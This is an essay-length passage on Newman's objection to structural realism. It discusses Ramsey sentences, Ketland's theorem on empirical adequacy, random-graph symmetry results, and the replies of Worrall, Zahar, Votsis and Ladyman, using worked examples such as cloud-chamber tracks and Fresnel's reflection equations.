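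In a large finite domain, then, an exact match between given relations will usually be the only one, so we can identify each member without names. Such a match would also be very surprising if the domains were unrelated. For two independently chosen patterns on 1,000 people, the chance that any of the 1,000! possible maps preserves structure is far below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. The matching and uniqueness claims can therefore both be very informative, provided that nobody chose the relations to make them true.

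However, the theorem counts possible patterns, and the relations we care about need not look like random ones. Sparse relations are one exception. If 1,000 people have an average of five acquaintances each, assigned at random, about seven will know nobody, and those seven are interchangeable. Infinite domains are another exception. Erdős and Rényi proved that a random pattern on infinitely many points almost certainly has a symmetry. *The Random Graph* (2013), a survey, describes a stronger result of theirs. If we take a countable infinity of points (points we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on) and flip a coin for each pair to decide whether to join them, then with probability 1 we get the same structure every time.

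We can match two infinite random patterns one point at a time. In such a pattern, for any two finite sets of points with no members in common, there is almost certainly another point joined to every point in the first set and none in the second. So whenever we take the next point of either pattern, the other contains a partner with the right connections to the points already paired. We can start by pairing any point of one with any point of the other, which is why the structure is so symmetric. For infinite random patterns, then, the matching claim is almost certain to be true and the uniqueness claim almost certain to be false. Neither is a matter of logic, since an infinite set of points with no lines matches none of these patterns.

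### When the match is only approximate

Measured relations contain errors, so in practice we have to accept maps that preserve most of a structure. The theorem about automorphisms does not show that only one map will do that, and another result in the same paper implies that more than one will. Erdős and Rényi consider how many people know exactly one of two given people, and so tell them apart. A person with v acquaintances among the other n − 1 tells apart v(n − 1 − v) pairs, which is largest when v is half of n − 1. Averaging over all pairs, they find that some two people are told apart by at most (n − 1)/2 others. If we swap these two in a perfect map, it goes wrong on at most two pairs for each person who tells them apart, or at most n − 1 pairs in all. With 1,000 people, that is at most 999 of the 499,500 pairs, so if we accept any map that is 99.8% correct, we have to accept at least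 two.

For a random pattern this does little harm, because a map that misplaces m of the 1,000 people gets roughly m in every thousand pairs wrong, as long as m is small. If we tolerate errors in 1% of pairs, we may misidentify about ten people. But other patterns can be much worse. Suppose the 1,000 people form two separate groups of 500 with the same internal pattern, except that one group has one extra pair of acquaintances. Suppose also that neither group has a symmetry. Exactly one map preserves this structure perfectly. The map that exchanges the two groups gets only two pairs wrong, but it misidentifies all 1,000 people.

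Errors can also make a match look unique when it isn't. Goldreich (2025) observes that if we measure the distance between graphs by the share of all pairs of vertices on which they differ, every graph is close to one without symmetries. A ring of 1,000 people has 2,000 automorphisms, but a record of it with a few stray links will usually have only the identity. If two domains both came from that faulty record, there would be exactly one perfect map between them, and it would be unique only because of the errors.

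Mathematicians study this as a problem of recovering a hidden pairing. They make two copies of a random graph, delete some lines from each at random as noise, scramble the points of one copy, and then try to work out which point is which. Without noise, the pairing can be recovered only if the graph has no automorphism other than the identity, as *Exact alignment recovery for correlated Erdős-Rényi graphs* (2017) explains. With noise, according to *Exact Matching of Random Graphs with Constant Correlation* (2021), the whole pairing can't be recovered when the average number of lines per point is below about log n, where n is the number of points, because some points have no lines. In dense graphs, recovery is possible in principle even with very heavy noise.

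*Matching recovery threshold for correlated random graphs* (2022) establishes a sharp threshold for partial recovery, on one side of which no method can correctly match any fixed fraction of the points. *Optimal recovery of correlated Erdős-Rényi graphs* (2025) determines almost exactly the largest fraction that any method could match correctly. These results assume that both copies come from one original and that "joined by a line" means the same thing in each.

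### Lutz's two readings of Russell

Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, argues that we can read Russell's claim about the physical world in two ways. On the first reading, we replace all the non-logical words in a theory of the external world with variables, and we know only that something fits the result. This is the existence claim, and it tells us only how many things there are. On the second reading, we know a structure "up to isomorphism", meaning that we know how the objects stand to one another but not which objects they are. Lutz calls this knowledge "far from trivial".

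The difference is easy to see with the four people. Write K for "knows". A full description says that K holds between A and B, B and C, C and D, and D and A, and between no other pair. If we replace the names with variables, we get:

there are four people w, x, y and z such that K holds between w and x, x and y, y and z, and z and w, but not between w and y or x and z.

This is true in 3 of the 64 patterns. If we also replace K with a variable, as in a Ramsey sentence, it becomes true in all 64. Lutz's informative reading keeps K and drops only the names.

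So the informative reading does not refute Newman's argument. A structure up to isomorphism is a class of isomorphic systems, each consisting of objects and relations. Four people do not belong to the class of rings, or to any other such class, until we say which relation among them we mean. Likewise, to say that the world belongs to a class, we have to treat it as a system that already has its relations. This is the given-relation claim, which Newman accepted from the start. Lutz seems to hold a similar view, since he says that on this reading Newman's objection just expresses structural realism. The objection is then that we don't know which objects are which, and a structural realist already believes that.

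We can still ask Russell which relation he means. If he answers "overlap in space-time", he gives up the doctrine that we know only structure, as he did in his letter to Newman. If he answers "whichever relation the world actually has", he needs a sense in which the world has one relation, or a short list of them, but not the others. Neither his own definition of a relation nor the phrase "up to isomorphism" supplies one.

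Russell's words support both readings. He defines the structure of a relation as "the class of relations similar to the given relation", which presupposes that we already have a relation. But his remark about "some character" of the causes of notes sounds like an existence claim, even though he ties the character to pitch.

### Votsis's defence of structural knowledge

Votsis concedes that the existence claim is uninformative, but he thinks structural realists are saying something more. He says we discover relations between observable things, work out the structure of those relations, and infer that the corresponding relations between unobservable things have the same structure. He argues that Newman's theorem does not make this knowledge trivial, because information can be important even if we could also have derived it without looking at the world. For example, we know from arithmetic alone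 that 133 + 123 = 256. If we count two collections of 133 and 123 objects one by one, we get the same number, but we have also learned something about those objects, and a miscount could have consequences.

The example doesn't help the existence claim, although it is right about counting. We can work out by arithmetic that 133 and 123 make 256, but not that there are 256 objects in the room, so counting them teaches us something we couldn't have derived. In the case of structure, we can derive without looking that some relation among the causes of our percepts has structure W, provided there are enough causes. Coming to believe that same sentence through observation doesn't make it rule out any more possibilities. For the comparison to work, observation would have to support a stronger claim, such as that the causes have structure W *with respect to how fast they vibrate*.

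Votsis also argues that observation favours some structures over others. Set theory allows every structure that the number of objects permits, whereas we select the structures that relations between observable things have. Four notes of different pitch can come in 24 orders from lowest to highest, and we hear one of them. This is information about the notes, but Votsis needs it to be information about their causes too, and whether it is depends on what he means by a "corresponding" relation. If he means just a list of pairs of causes that we copy from the order of the notes, the relation is no better than the R in the Ramsey sentence about pitch. If he means the relation that *makes* one note sound higher than another, the claim that there is one could be false, because high notes may have nothing in common except that they sound high to us.

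In a later paper, *The Upward Path to Structural Realism*, Votsis commits himself to something like the stronger version. The physical structure has to be isomorphic to the observed one, and its members also have to cause the things we observe. This makes the claim informative by using "cause" as a relation we already understand, so, like Hamilton's defence of Russell, it gives up the view that we know only structure.

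Votsis's last argument answers a different complaint. He quotes James Ladyman's view that the basic problem is that structure cannot uniquely pick out any relation in the world. In Votsis's example, someone paints a line between every two people who know each other, and between no others. Acquaintance and being joined by paint are different relations with the same structure on the same people, so knowing the structure will never tell us which one we have in mind. Votsis replies that nobody can do better, drawing on the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument that we can say what our words refer to only by using further words, whose reference is open to the same question. Observation and structure can narrow down the possible interpretations, and Votsis thinks a realist can accept the ones that remain.

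This is a reasonable answer to anyone who demands a unique interpretation, but the existence claim would be trivial even without that demand. Learning that an unknown relation R makes a ring of four people reduces the candidates for R from 64 to 3, but all 64 patterns in which the four might actually know one another remain possible. Quine's worry about what exactly "acquaintance" refers to, and whether a line of paint would do as well, is fair. But someone who keeps using the word, with whatever meaning it has, can still find out that acquaintance does not make a ring.

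## The Ramsey sentence version of Demopoulos, Friedman and Ketland

Newman's argument concerned one doctrine in Russell's *The Analysis of Matter*. The philosopher Richard Braithwaite used it against the physicist Arthur Eddington in 1940, and *An Addendum to Demopoulos and Friedman (1985)* (1989) finds that Eddington misunderstood how general it was. Votsis recounts that Newman's paper then went almost unnoticed until 1985, when William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman applied it to scientific theories in general. *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, a 1989 printing of their argument, treats Russell's doctrine as an early form of the view that a theory's Ramsey sentence contains all the knowledge the theory gives us.

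A theory can be written as Θ(O, T), where O stands for its observational terms and T for its theoretical ones. Its Ramsey sentence is ∃X Θ(O, X). On Demopoulos and Friedman's reading, Russell was willing to accept a sentence of this form as the proper statement of our scientific knowledge in 1927, two years before Ramsey wrote "Theories". Newman attacked a slightly different doctrine, in which every word for something in the external world becomes a variable. In a Ramsey sentence the observational terms keep their meanings, so the sentence can be false because of something we observe.

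Demopoulos and Friedman therefore needed a different conclusion from Newman's. They argue that if a theory is consistent and all its purely observational consequences are true, then the truth of its Ramsey sentence "follows as a theorem of set theory or second-order logic", provided there are the right number of objects. (Second-order logic allows us to write "there is a relation such that" as well as "there is an object such that".) A consistent theory has a model, a collection of objects and relations that makes it true. If we pair the model's objects with the objects in the world, we can carry the theoretical relations across as in Newman's proof, and this is enough to make the Ramsey sentence true.

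They conclude that replacing theoretical terms with variables "trivializes physics", because it makes all theories with the same observational consequences equally true. If the Ramsey sentence contains everything we can know, someone who thinks the causes of higher notes vibrate faster doesn't really disagree with someone who thinks those causes are heavier.

### Russell, Ramsey and Carnap

The result is awkward for Russell because he meant *The Analysis of Matter* to be his break with phenomenalism. In 1914 he had hoped to define physical objects in terms of actual and possible perceptions, so that statements about the physical world would follow from statements about perception. By 1927 he believed in events that nobody perceives. But if his statements about those events are true by logic, given only that there are enough of them, they follow from any statement, including statements about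 perception. Demopoulos and Friedman point out that this nearly guarantees the phenomenalist thesis Russell wanted to reject.

Russell could have accepted that the theoretical part of physics is stipulated, as many philosophers of science did in the years around his book. Demopoulos and Friedman find him unusual because he wanted both to confine our theoretical knowledge to structure and to say that we discover the structure of the world rather than stipulate it.

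A theory and its Ramsey sentence have the same observational consequences, so the Ramsey sentence is adequate for someone who wants only to record what a theory implies about observable things. The difficulty arises for a realist who offers it as a statement of what science has discovered about unobservable things.

Rudolf Carnap faced a similar problem in *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (1928), where he tried to define every scientific concept by its formal properties alone. His system has a single basic relation, recollected similarity, which holds between experiences. To remove even this term, Carnap proposed to define it as the only relation with a certain formal pattern. But he saw that other relations would share the pattern, since permuting the experiences generally produces a different relation with the same pattern. He therefore added that the relation must be "founded", meaning,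 roughly, that we can experience it and that it is natural, and he suggested that foundedness might be a basic concept of logic. This is close to the unanalysable "importance" that Newman called absurd, and Demopoulos and Friedman agree with Newman.

Carnap later held that a theory's Ramsey sentence gives its synthetic content, the part whose truth depends on what the world is like. Demopoulos and Friedman's result applies directly to that view, although Friedman later argued that it is not a problem for Carnap, since Carnap was not defending realism.

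Demopoulos and Friedman also noticed that Hilary Putnam had rediscovered much of the argument. Putnam takes a consistent theory whose observational consequences are true, pairs the objects of one of its models with the objects in the world, and lets each theoretical term refer to whatever the pairing assigns to it, which makes the theory true. Putnam used this against realists who hold that even an ideal theory might be false. Demopoulos and Friedman conclude, more cautiously, that something is wrong with any account on which observation and structure alone fix what theoretical terms refer to. They call the pairing arbitrary, but it cannot be entirely arbitrary if the observational terms already have their meanings. It has to pair visible things in the model with visible things in the world that have the same observable properties, and a model that allows this may not exist.

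### A gap in the argument

Jeffrey Ketland also found that gap in Demopoulos and Friedman's claim. Ketland (2013), in *Does the Truth of a Ramsey Sentence Reduce to its Observational Consequences?*, gives a simple counterexample he learned from a 1978 paper by the logician Johan van Benthem. The original uses the natural numbers, but we can tell it with days.

Suppose that the observable objects are an endless row of days, starting with day 0, and that our observational vocabulary allows us to mention day 0 and the day after any given day. A theory introduces the theoretical term "lucky" with three axioms:

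- Some day is lucky.
- Day 0 is not lucky.
- If a day is not lucky, the next day is not lucky either.

The Ramsey sentence is true only if some set of days has these properties. No set does, because a set that excludes day 0 must also exclude day 1, then day 2, and so on through the whole row. Ketland's 2013 version omits the axiom about 0, and without that axiom the counterexample fails.

But the theory is consistent in ordinary first-order logic, which quantifies only over objects. To derive a contradiction from a lucky day, we would need to know how many steps it is from day 0, and the axioms don't specify this. The theory therefore has models, and in these the row contains extra "days" that can't be reached by counting from day 0, and the extra days are the lucky ones. We can choose a model whose row satisfies exactly the same observational sentences as the real one. So every observational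 consequence of the theory is true of the real days, but the Ramsey sentence is still false.

The trouble arises only with infinitely many objects. Ketland's second paper, *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification, II*, proves that Demopoulos and Friedman's original claim holds if the domain is finite and observational sentences may quantify over everything in it. With a finite vocabulary, the reason is that one long observational sentence can describe the whole domain, including how many objects there are and which observational relations hold between them. If no model of the theory fitted that description, the theory would imply that the description is false, and so would have a false observational consequence.

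### Ketland's theorem

To repair the claim in general, Ketland, in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification* (2004), replaces "all the observational consequences are true" with a stronger condition on models. He divides the objects in the world into a domain of observable ones, such as chairs, bar magnets and the pointers of voltmeters, and a domain of unobservable ones, such as point particles. A theory has separate variables for each domain and three sorts of predicate:

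- Observational predicates (O) apply only to observable objects.
- Theoretical predicates (T) apply only to unobservable objects.
- Mixed predicates (M) relate observable objects to unobservable ones.

The theory is Θ(O, M, T), and its Ramsey sentence replaces both the mixed and the theoretical predicates with variables:

∃Y ∃Z Θ(O, Y, Z)

The Ramsey sentence keeps its variables for unobservable objects, since ramsification removes only predicates. A model of the theory has one domain of observable objects and one of unobservable objects, with relations of each sort. Ketland calls a model full if its relations include every set of objects, pairs and so on that respects the division between the domains. A full model is empirically correct if its observable objects, with their observational relations, are isomorphic to the actual observable objects with theirs. It is "T-cardinality correct"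 if it has as many unobservable objects as there actually are.

Ketland proved that a theory's Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a full model that is empirically correct and T-cardinality correct.

Suppose first that the Ramsey sentence is true. Then some relations Y, between observable and unobservable objects, and Z, among unobservable objects, satisfy the theory. We can build a model from the actual objects, the actual observational relations, and Y and Z. This model is empirically correct because its observable part is the actual one, and it has the right number of unobservable objects because they are the actual ones.

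For the other direction, suppose that the theory has a full model with both properties. Because the model is empirically correct, there is a one-to-one map φ from its observable objects to the actual ones that preserves the observational relations. Because the numbers match, there is also a one-to-one map ψ from its unobservable objects to the actual ones. We now define Y and Z by carrying the model's relations across:

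Y(φ(a), ψ(b)) exactly when a and b stand in the model's mixed relation

Z(ψ(b), ψ(c)) exactly when b and c stand in the model's theoretical relation

Together, φ and ψ are an isomorphism from the model to the actual objects with the relations O, Y and Z. Isomorphic systems satisfy the same sentences, so the theory is true of O, Y and Z, and therefore the Ramsey sentence is true.

This is Newman's proof with the added condition that φ must agree with what we observe. The map ψ has no such condition, so it can send the model's electrons to any unobservable objects.

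Ketland compares the result with constructive empiricism, Bas van Fraassen's view that to accept a theory we need only believe it to be empirically adequate. On Ketland's definition, a theory is empirically adequate if it has an empirically correct full model. Worrall and Zahar had offered the Ramsey sentence as a middle way, in which we believe more than van Fraassen does but less than a realist who thinks the whole theory is approximately true. By the theorem, the Ramsey sentence adds to empirical adequacy only a claim about the number of unobservable objects.

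### Five tracks and their electrons

Suppose that there are five tracks in a cloud chamber, a device in which charged particles leave visible trails, and consider this theory:

Each track is produced by exactly one electron, and no electron produces two tracks.

"Track" is observational, "electron" is theoretical, and "produces" is mixed, because it relates unobservable objects to observable ones. The Ramsey sentence is "There is a set E of unobservable objects, and a relation P between unobservable and observable objects, such that for each track, exactly one member of E bears P to it, and no member of E bears P to two tracks."

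If this sentence is true, five tracks require five different members of E, so there are at least five unobservable objects. Conversely, if there are at least five, the sentence is true, because we can choose any five of them as E, pair them off with the tracks, and let P hold only between partners. The five could be air molecules in the next room. If there are exactly five unobservable objects, 120 relations will serve as P, because there are 120 ways to pair five objects with five tracks.

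So the Ramsey sentence is true exactly when there are at least five unobservable objects. Even then, the theory could be false in many ways. One electron might have produced two of the tracks, or particles of another kind might have produced all five.

Even the requirement of five objects may be easy to meet. Ketland lists real numbers and space-time points, as well as particles, among the unobservable objects. If numbers are allowed, then 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 can stand in for the electrons, and the sentence is true even if there are no particles. A structural realist who wants the requirement to constrain the physical world has to keep mathematical objects out of the domain, and so needs a non-structural way to tell physical objects from numbers.

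### More than a number

In this example the Ramsey sentence only constrains how many objects there are, because the theory has no observational consequences and allows any number of tracks, of any shape. People often state the result as if every Ramsey sentence were like this. In a blog post, *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism*, Ketland quotes Worrall's version, in which the Ramsey sentence "amounts in essence to a mere cardinality constraint", and replies that this contradicts the theorem.

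We can see the mistake by adding to the theory that every track an electron produces bends to the left. The theory then implies that all the tracks bend to the left. The new Ramsey sentence keeps the words "track" and "bends to the left", so it is false if one of the five tracks is straight, however many unobservable objects there are. It is true exactly when all five tracks bend to the left and there are at least five unobservable objects. So the Ramsey sentence requires the theory to be empirically adequate, and adds only a condition on the number of unobservable objects.

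Zahar (2004), in *Ramseyfication and structural realism*, defends the Ramsey sentence against the charge that it reduces to a trivial statement about the size of the domain. He thinks this charge ignores the central role of observation in science. He is right about that, but Ketland's theorem already allows for observation. Worrall has a further answer to the theorem, which depends on how much we should count as empirical content.

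The condition on the number of unobservable objects can also be that it is even or infinite, rather than that it reaches a minimum. Suppose a theory implies that every unobservable object has exactly one partner, that nothing is its own partner, and that partnership is mutual. Replacing "partner" with a variable gives this condition. The theorem's two conditions, empirical correctness and the right number of unobservable objects, must also hold of the same model. Suppose there are five tracks and only three unobservable objects. The electron theory has an empirically correct model with five tracks and five electrons, and another model with three tracks and three electrons, which has the right number of unobservable objects. No model meets both conditions, so the Ramsey sentence is false.

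### Keeping the mixed predicates

In another post, *The Newman Objection to Ramsey-Sentence Structuralism, II*, Ketland names three points at which someone might question the argument: how we formalise theories, how we define empirical adequacy, and what the relation variables range over. He thinks the conclusion remains "more or less invariant" under various changes to them. The first and third deserve testing, starting with the mixed predicates.

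Ketland found no discussion of how to treat mixed predicates, and so replaced them with variables "pending further clarification". Cruse later argued that they should count as observational and stay in the sentence. According to a theorem in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification, II*, the Ramsey sentence is then true exactly when the theory has a full model whose observable and unobservable objects, with both the observational and the mixed relations, are isomorphic to the actual ones. Ketland says that keeping the mixed predicates achieves little, because what a theory implies about how unobservable objects relate to one another still reduces to a claim about how many there are.

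For the five tracks, if "produces" keeps its meaning, the Ramsey sentence becomes "There is a set E of unobservable objects such that exactly one member of E produces each track, and no member of E produces two." This is true exactly when each track has a producer that made no other track. If a single particle made all five tracks, the sentence is false however many other objects exist, because only that particle could account for the tracks, and E can't include an object that produced more than one. The sentence is therefore a claim about the causes of the tracks, which we can't establish by counting objects. But nothing requires the members of E to be electrons. Adding that any two electrons repel each other, with "repel" replaced by a variable, adds no constraint, since there is always some relation that holds between every two members of E.

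How much the change helps therefore depends on the theory. *Ramseyfication and theoretical content*, by Melia and Saatsi, defends keeping some mixed predicates. According to *Ramsey equivalence* (2016), their examples include "is a part of", "is located in" and "has velocity v". With these predicates a realist can make claims about where particles are and how fast they move that could be false. *Ramsey equivalence* calls this manoeuvre "deckchair-shuffling", because a general version of Ketland's theorem, which does not need two domains, applies to whichever predicates we replace. It does apply to them, but this doesn't show that the predicates we keep are unimportant.

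The drawback is that we must understand "produces" or "is a part of" when applied to things nobody can observe. Russell made the same concession when he told Newman that co-punctuality could hold between percepts and other events. Demopoulos and Friedman remark that Russell's earlier theory did not allow us to be acquainted with relations between percepts and other events, such as causality and contiguity in space and time. They add that we "now find that we can assume this" because the theory got into trouble without it. They don't rule the solution out, but they want an account of acquaintance that would justify it.

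Ketland's division of the predicates is also artificial, as he admits. My thumb is part of my hand, some blood cells are parts of my thumb, and some molecules are parts of those cells. On his scheme these sentences need three different predicates, one observational, one mixed and one theoretical, although "part of" seems to mean the same thing each time. If we instead use one predicate for all three and count it as observational, the Ramsey sentence is true exactly when the theory has a full model that matches the world in all its observational relations, including those among unobservable objects. This condition is stronger than empirical adequacy. A theory on which nothing is smaller than the smallest visible speck of dust may fit everything we can see, but if "smaller than" applies to atoms, its Ramsey sentence is false. So the Ramsey sentence reduces to constructive empiricism only if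 observational words don't apply to anything we can't observe, and a structural realist has reason to deny that.

### Which relations there are

The other assumption is that the variables Y and Z range over every set of pairs. Demopoulos and Friedman point out that this was less settled in the 1920s than it is now. To prove by logic alone that relations with the structure of modern physics exist, we need an infinite set and the set of all its subsets. Modern second-order logic provides both, but in Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* (1921) neither logic nor mathematics includes such assumptions. On Wittgenstein's conception, a sentence made up only of variables and logical words could be an empirical claim after all. But few people would now give up the mathematics of infinite sets to save Russell's doctrine, since physics relies on that mathematics.

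A more direct change is to let only some sets count as relations, as in what *Ramsey equivalence* calls frame semantics. Each model then comes with a list of the sets that the second-order variables range over. For example, if a theory is that there is exactly one thing and it is charged, its Ramsey sentence is that there is exactly one thing and it belongs to some set on the list. In a world with one object, this is true if the set containing that object is on the list and false if the list is empty, so the number of objects no longer determines whether the Ramsey sentence is true.

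This makes the Ramsey sentence too sensitive to wording. Suppose that "neutral" means "not charged". Then "something is charged" and "something is not neutral" are the same theory in different words. Their Ramsey sentences are "there is a set that something belongs to" and "there is a set that something does not belong to". If the only set on the list contains every object, the first is true and the second is false. A structural realist can hardly accept this, because the structure of a theory should not depend on which of two opposite words we choose.

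We can avoid the problem by requiring the list to include every set we can define from those already on it. If the set of charged objects is on the list, the set of uncharged objects must be too. Models of this kind are called Henkin structures. The proof of Ketland's theorem no longer works if we limit the relations in this way, because the sets we get by carrying relations across ψ may not be on the list.

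Whether this limit matters depends on what we allow in a definition. If we may name objects, we can define any finite set by listing its members, which *Ramsey equivalence* takes to be Newman's point when he defines a relation among four objects by listing its pairs. Infinite sets may need infinitely long definitions, but according to the paper there is no good reason to forbid these in metaphysics. If we may not use names, two objects that some automorphism exchanges must belong to the same definable sets, so in a symmetrical world many sets remain off the list. But Melia and Saatsi argue that symmetrical worlds are extremely rare, and Erdős and Rényi's theorem about random patterns partly supports this for large finite worlds. In a world without symmetries, each object fits a description that nothing else fits, so we can define any set by joining such descriptions with "or". Air molecules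 differ in position and speed, so if the list includes relations of position and speed, it also includes the set of those five molecules in the next room and a relation that pairs each of them with a track.

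## The replies of Worrall and Ladyman

Structural realism still has defenders because it offers a way to settle an old dispute about whether to believe scientific theories. According to the no-miracles argument, which Hilary Putnam made famous, the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. According to the pessimistic meta-induction, associated with Larry Laudan, scientists have rejected many successful theories, so we should expect ours to be rejected too. In 1989 John Worrall proposed that both arguments are largely right, because theories can describe the structure of the unobservable world correctly while being wrong about what it consists of.

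### What survived from Fresnel to Maxwell

Worrall's main example is the nineteenth-century theory of light. Augustin Fresnel worked out equations for how much light a surface such as glass reflects, taking light to be a vibration in the ether, an elastic solid supposed to fill all of space. James Clerk Maxwell's theory later replaced the ether with the electromagnetic field, which is not a solid, but Fresnel's equations remained. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007), Ladyman quotes Worrall's conclusion that the continuity is "one of form or structure, not of content".

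One of Fresnel's equations deals with light that vibrates at right angles to the plane containing the incoming and reflected rays. Let i be the angle at which the light arrives, measured from a line perpendicular to the glass, and r the angle at which the rest of it travels on inside. Leaving out a minus sign:

reflected amplitude / incoming amplitude = sin(i − r) / sin(i + r)

The amplitude is the size of the vibration, and the brightness of a beam is proportional to the square of the amplitude. If the light reaches ordinary glass at 45°, r is about 28° and the ratio is about 0.30, so the glass reflects about 9% of this light. Fresnel's and Maxwell's theories both give this figure, although Fresnel thought the amplitude described the motion of the ether and in Maxwell's theory it is the strength of an electric field.

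Worrall took the idea from Henri Poincaré. As Frigg and Votsis recount, Poincaré thought that the equations stay true because they express real relations, and that words such as "motion" and "electric current" only name images of objects that nature hides from us. The philosopher Mark Newman (not the M. H. A. Newman of 1928), in *Ramsey Sentence Realism as an Answer to the Pessimistic Meta-Induction* (2005), summarises Worrall's view that Fresnel correctly took optical phenomena to depend on "something or other" that changes periodically at right angles to the light.

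"Something or other" is close to the wording of a Ramsey sentence and has the same problem. If we replace "amplitude" with a variable, the reflection equation becomes the claim that there is a quantity X whose square is proportional to the brightness of each beam, and whose values for the reflected and incoming beams have the ratio above. If any assignment of numbers to beams counts as a quantity, we can let X be the square root of the brightness. The claim is then true exactly when the glass reflects the right share of the light at every angle, which we can check with a light meter, without any view about what light is. Fresnel's whole theory covers much more than reflection, but Ketland's theorem applies to it too. By that theorem, a Ramsey sentence adds to empirical adequacy only a condition on the number of unobservable objects.

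Critics have also asked how much one example can prove. Worrall concedes that equations seldom survive intact. More often they reappear as limiting cases of later ones, as Isaac Newton's law of motion does in general relativity. Mark Newman doubts that this is enough, since quantum mechanical equations concern operators and classical ones concern ordinary functions, and similarity between the symbols proves little. He also objects that the view fits only the mathematical sciences.

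Ladyman gives an example without equations. Chemists once believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory replaced the phlogiston theory, but supporters of both classed burning, breathing and the calcination of metals (turning them to powder by heating) as one kind of process, and the smelting of ore as its reverse. The classification survived although phlogiston does not exist. But an anti-realist can keep a classification of observable processes as easily as a realist can. Ruyant (2018), in *Structural Realism or Modal Empiricism?*, reports a similar case from biology, in which Kyle Stanford argues that Francis Galton's law of heredity agrees with Gregor Mendel's theory only about what we can observe.

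Mark Newman thinks Worrall's "structure" is ambiguous. If it means an abstract pattern, it doesn't single out any relation in the world. If it means the particular relations that have the pattern, then knowing the structure is knowing what traditional realists say we know. M. H. A. Newman had offered Russell much the same choice. Worrall and Zahar answer by keeping the pattern and tying it more firmly to observation, while Ladyman changes what counts as a relation.

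### Keeping the observational terms

Worrall and Elie Zahar accept that a theory's Ramsey sentence contains everything we can learn from the theory. Zahar argues that Newman's objection to Russell depended on an "easily corrigible oversight". On his account, Russell used observations to infer the structure of the physical world and then left the observational terms out of the result. If Russell had kept them, observation could have refuted the result.

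Zahar gives an example in symbols, which we can restate using ravens. Suppose a theory is that all ravens have a certain gene and that everything with the gene is black. Its Ramsey sentence is "There is a property that all ravens have and only black things have". If there is such a property, every raven has it and is therefore black, and if all ravens are black, then blackness is such a property. So the Ramsey sentence is equivalent to "All ravens are black", and a white raven would refute it.

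Demopoulos and Friedman had allowed for this, since they claimed only that the content of a Ramsey sentence *over and above* its observational content is trivial. Zahar replies that nobody can define this "over and above" satisfactorily. Even if we had a report on every observable thing in the world, and every raven in the reports were black, the reports would not logically imply that all ravens are black, because they are consistent with there being another raven. So a Ramsey sentence that implies that all ravens are black goes beyond the reports, and what it adds is neither a truth of logic nor a claim about how many things there are. If we instead count "All ravens are black" as part of the observational content, Demopoulos and Friedman are claiming only that the Ramsey sentence follows from itself.

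This argument needs a raven that the reports leave out. Since the reports cover every observable thing, that raven would have to be unobservable. If we add "and these are all the observable things", and if only observable things can be ravens, the reports do imply that all ravens are black. Van Fraassen's notion of empirical adequacy already includes this addition, since an empirically adequate theory has to be right about everything observable, including events in the distant past and future. Frigg and Votsis accordingly say that Zahar equivocates on "over and above", because he takes observational content to consist of reports of single events, while the theorem is about the whole observable part of the world.

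Zahar is more persuasive about what the Ramsey sentence leaves out. A theory is equivalent to its Ramsey sentence together with the conditional "if the Ramsey sentence is true, the theory is true". Zahar proves that this conditional has no observational consequences of its own. Write the theory as Θ(O, T), and suppose that the conditional implied some sentence Z with no theoretical terms. The implication would hold whatever T meant, so Z would also follow from:

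there is an X such that, if the Ramsey sentence is true, then Θ(O, X)

But this is a truth of logic. If the Ramsey sentence is true, some X satisfies Θ(O, X), and if it is false, any X will do. Z follows from a truth of logic, so it is one too, and we cannot test it by observation.

So no observation could count against the theory without also counting against its Ramsey sentence. Zahar adds that we cannot choose between them on grounds of simplicity, because they have the same form apart from the quantifiers. Rudolf Carnap had called the conditional analytic, or true by virtue of what its terms mean. Zahar disagrees, since if all ravens are black but some lack the gene, the Ramsey sentence is true and the theory false. He calls the conditional "metaphysical" in Karl Popper's sense, meaning that no observation could refute it. He therefore thinks that the theory has more content than its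 Ramsey sentence, but that we never have a reason to believe the extra part.

### Is it still realism?

Van Fraassen, an anti-realist, also declines to believe the extra part. In *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism*, Ketland says that this similarity to constructive empiricism is the real objection. He complains that defenders hide it by redefining "empiricism" much more strictly than van Fraassen does.

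The complaint applies to Zahar's argument about reports. Someone who believes that all ravens are black does commit to more than very strict empiricists, such as the logical positivists Zahar mentions, who treated universal statements as rules of inference rather than as propositions. But van Fraassen also accepts that all ravens are black. Worrall and Zahar are right that a Ramsey sentence can be rich and refutable, but wrong to think that this separates them from anti-realism.

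Zahar anticipates the charge that structural realism does not deserve its name, and calls it purely terminological. Poincaré, Pierre Duhem and Russell, he says, all instinctively believed in a structured reality that does not depend on our minds. That may be so, but we can also test whether structural realism explains why theories succeed, as the no-miracles argument says realism should. Suppose we ask why the glass reflects 9% of the light at 45°, and the answer is that there is some quantity which has the right ratio and whose square is proportional to the brightness. The square root of the brightness is such a quantity, so this answer only describes the reflection again.

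Ruyant similarly objects that the Ramsey sentence states a theory's success but does not explain it. He reports Worrall and Zahar's answer that the Ramsey sentence expresses all of a theory's empirical consequences, past, present and future, in the most compact way possible, and that this is informative. Ruyant replies that a constructive empiricist believes the same consequences, and that the compact formulation may not survive theory change.

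The realist has a better case when choosing between rival theories, and here Zahar does go further than van Fraassen. Jane English proved that if neither of two theories has a false observational consequence, their Ramsey sentences don't contradict each other, even if the theories do. Zahar thinks that a structural realist can accept both Ramsey sentences, just as a mathematician accepts that one set has both an algebraic and a topological structure. But he lets a more demanding realist add that the world realises the more unified of the two theories. On that view, Kepler's near-elliptical orbits really exist, and the complicated curves of an astronomy rewritten to keep the Earth at rest do not.

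This is realism, but it comes from the principle about unity. Both Ramsey sentences are true, and the realist uses the principle to decide which of the relations that satisfy them to take seriously. Zahar's best historical example leads to the same conclusion. Newton's mechanics and William Rowan Hamilton's reformulation of it make the same predictions, but the form of Hamilton's equations carried over into quantum mechanics. Zahar infers that the two had different structures all along. But if they agree about everything observable, and about how many unobservable objects there could be, then by Ketland's theorem their Ramsey sentences are true in exactly the same circumstances, and so do not express whatever difference in structure there is.

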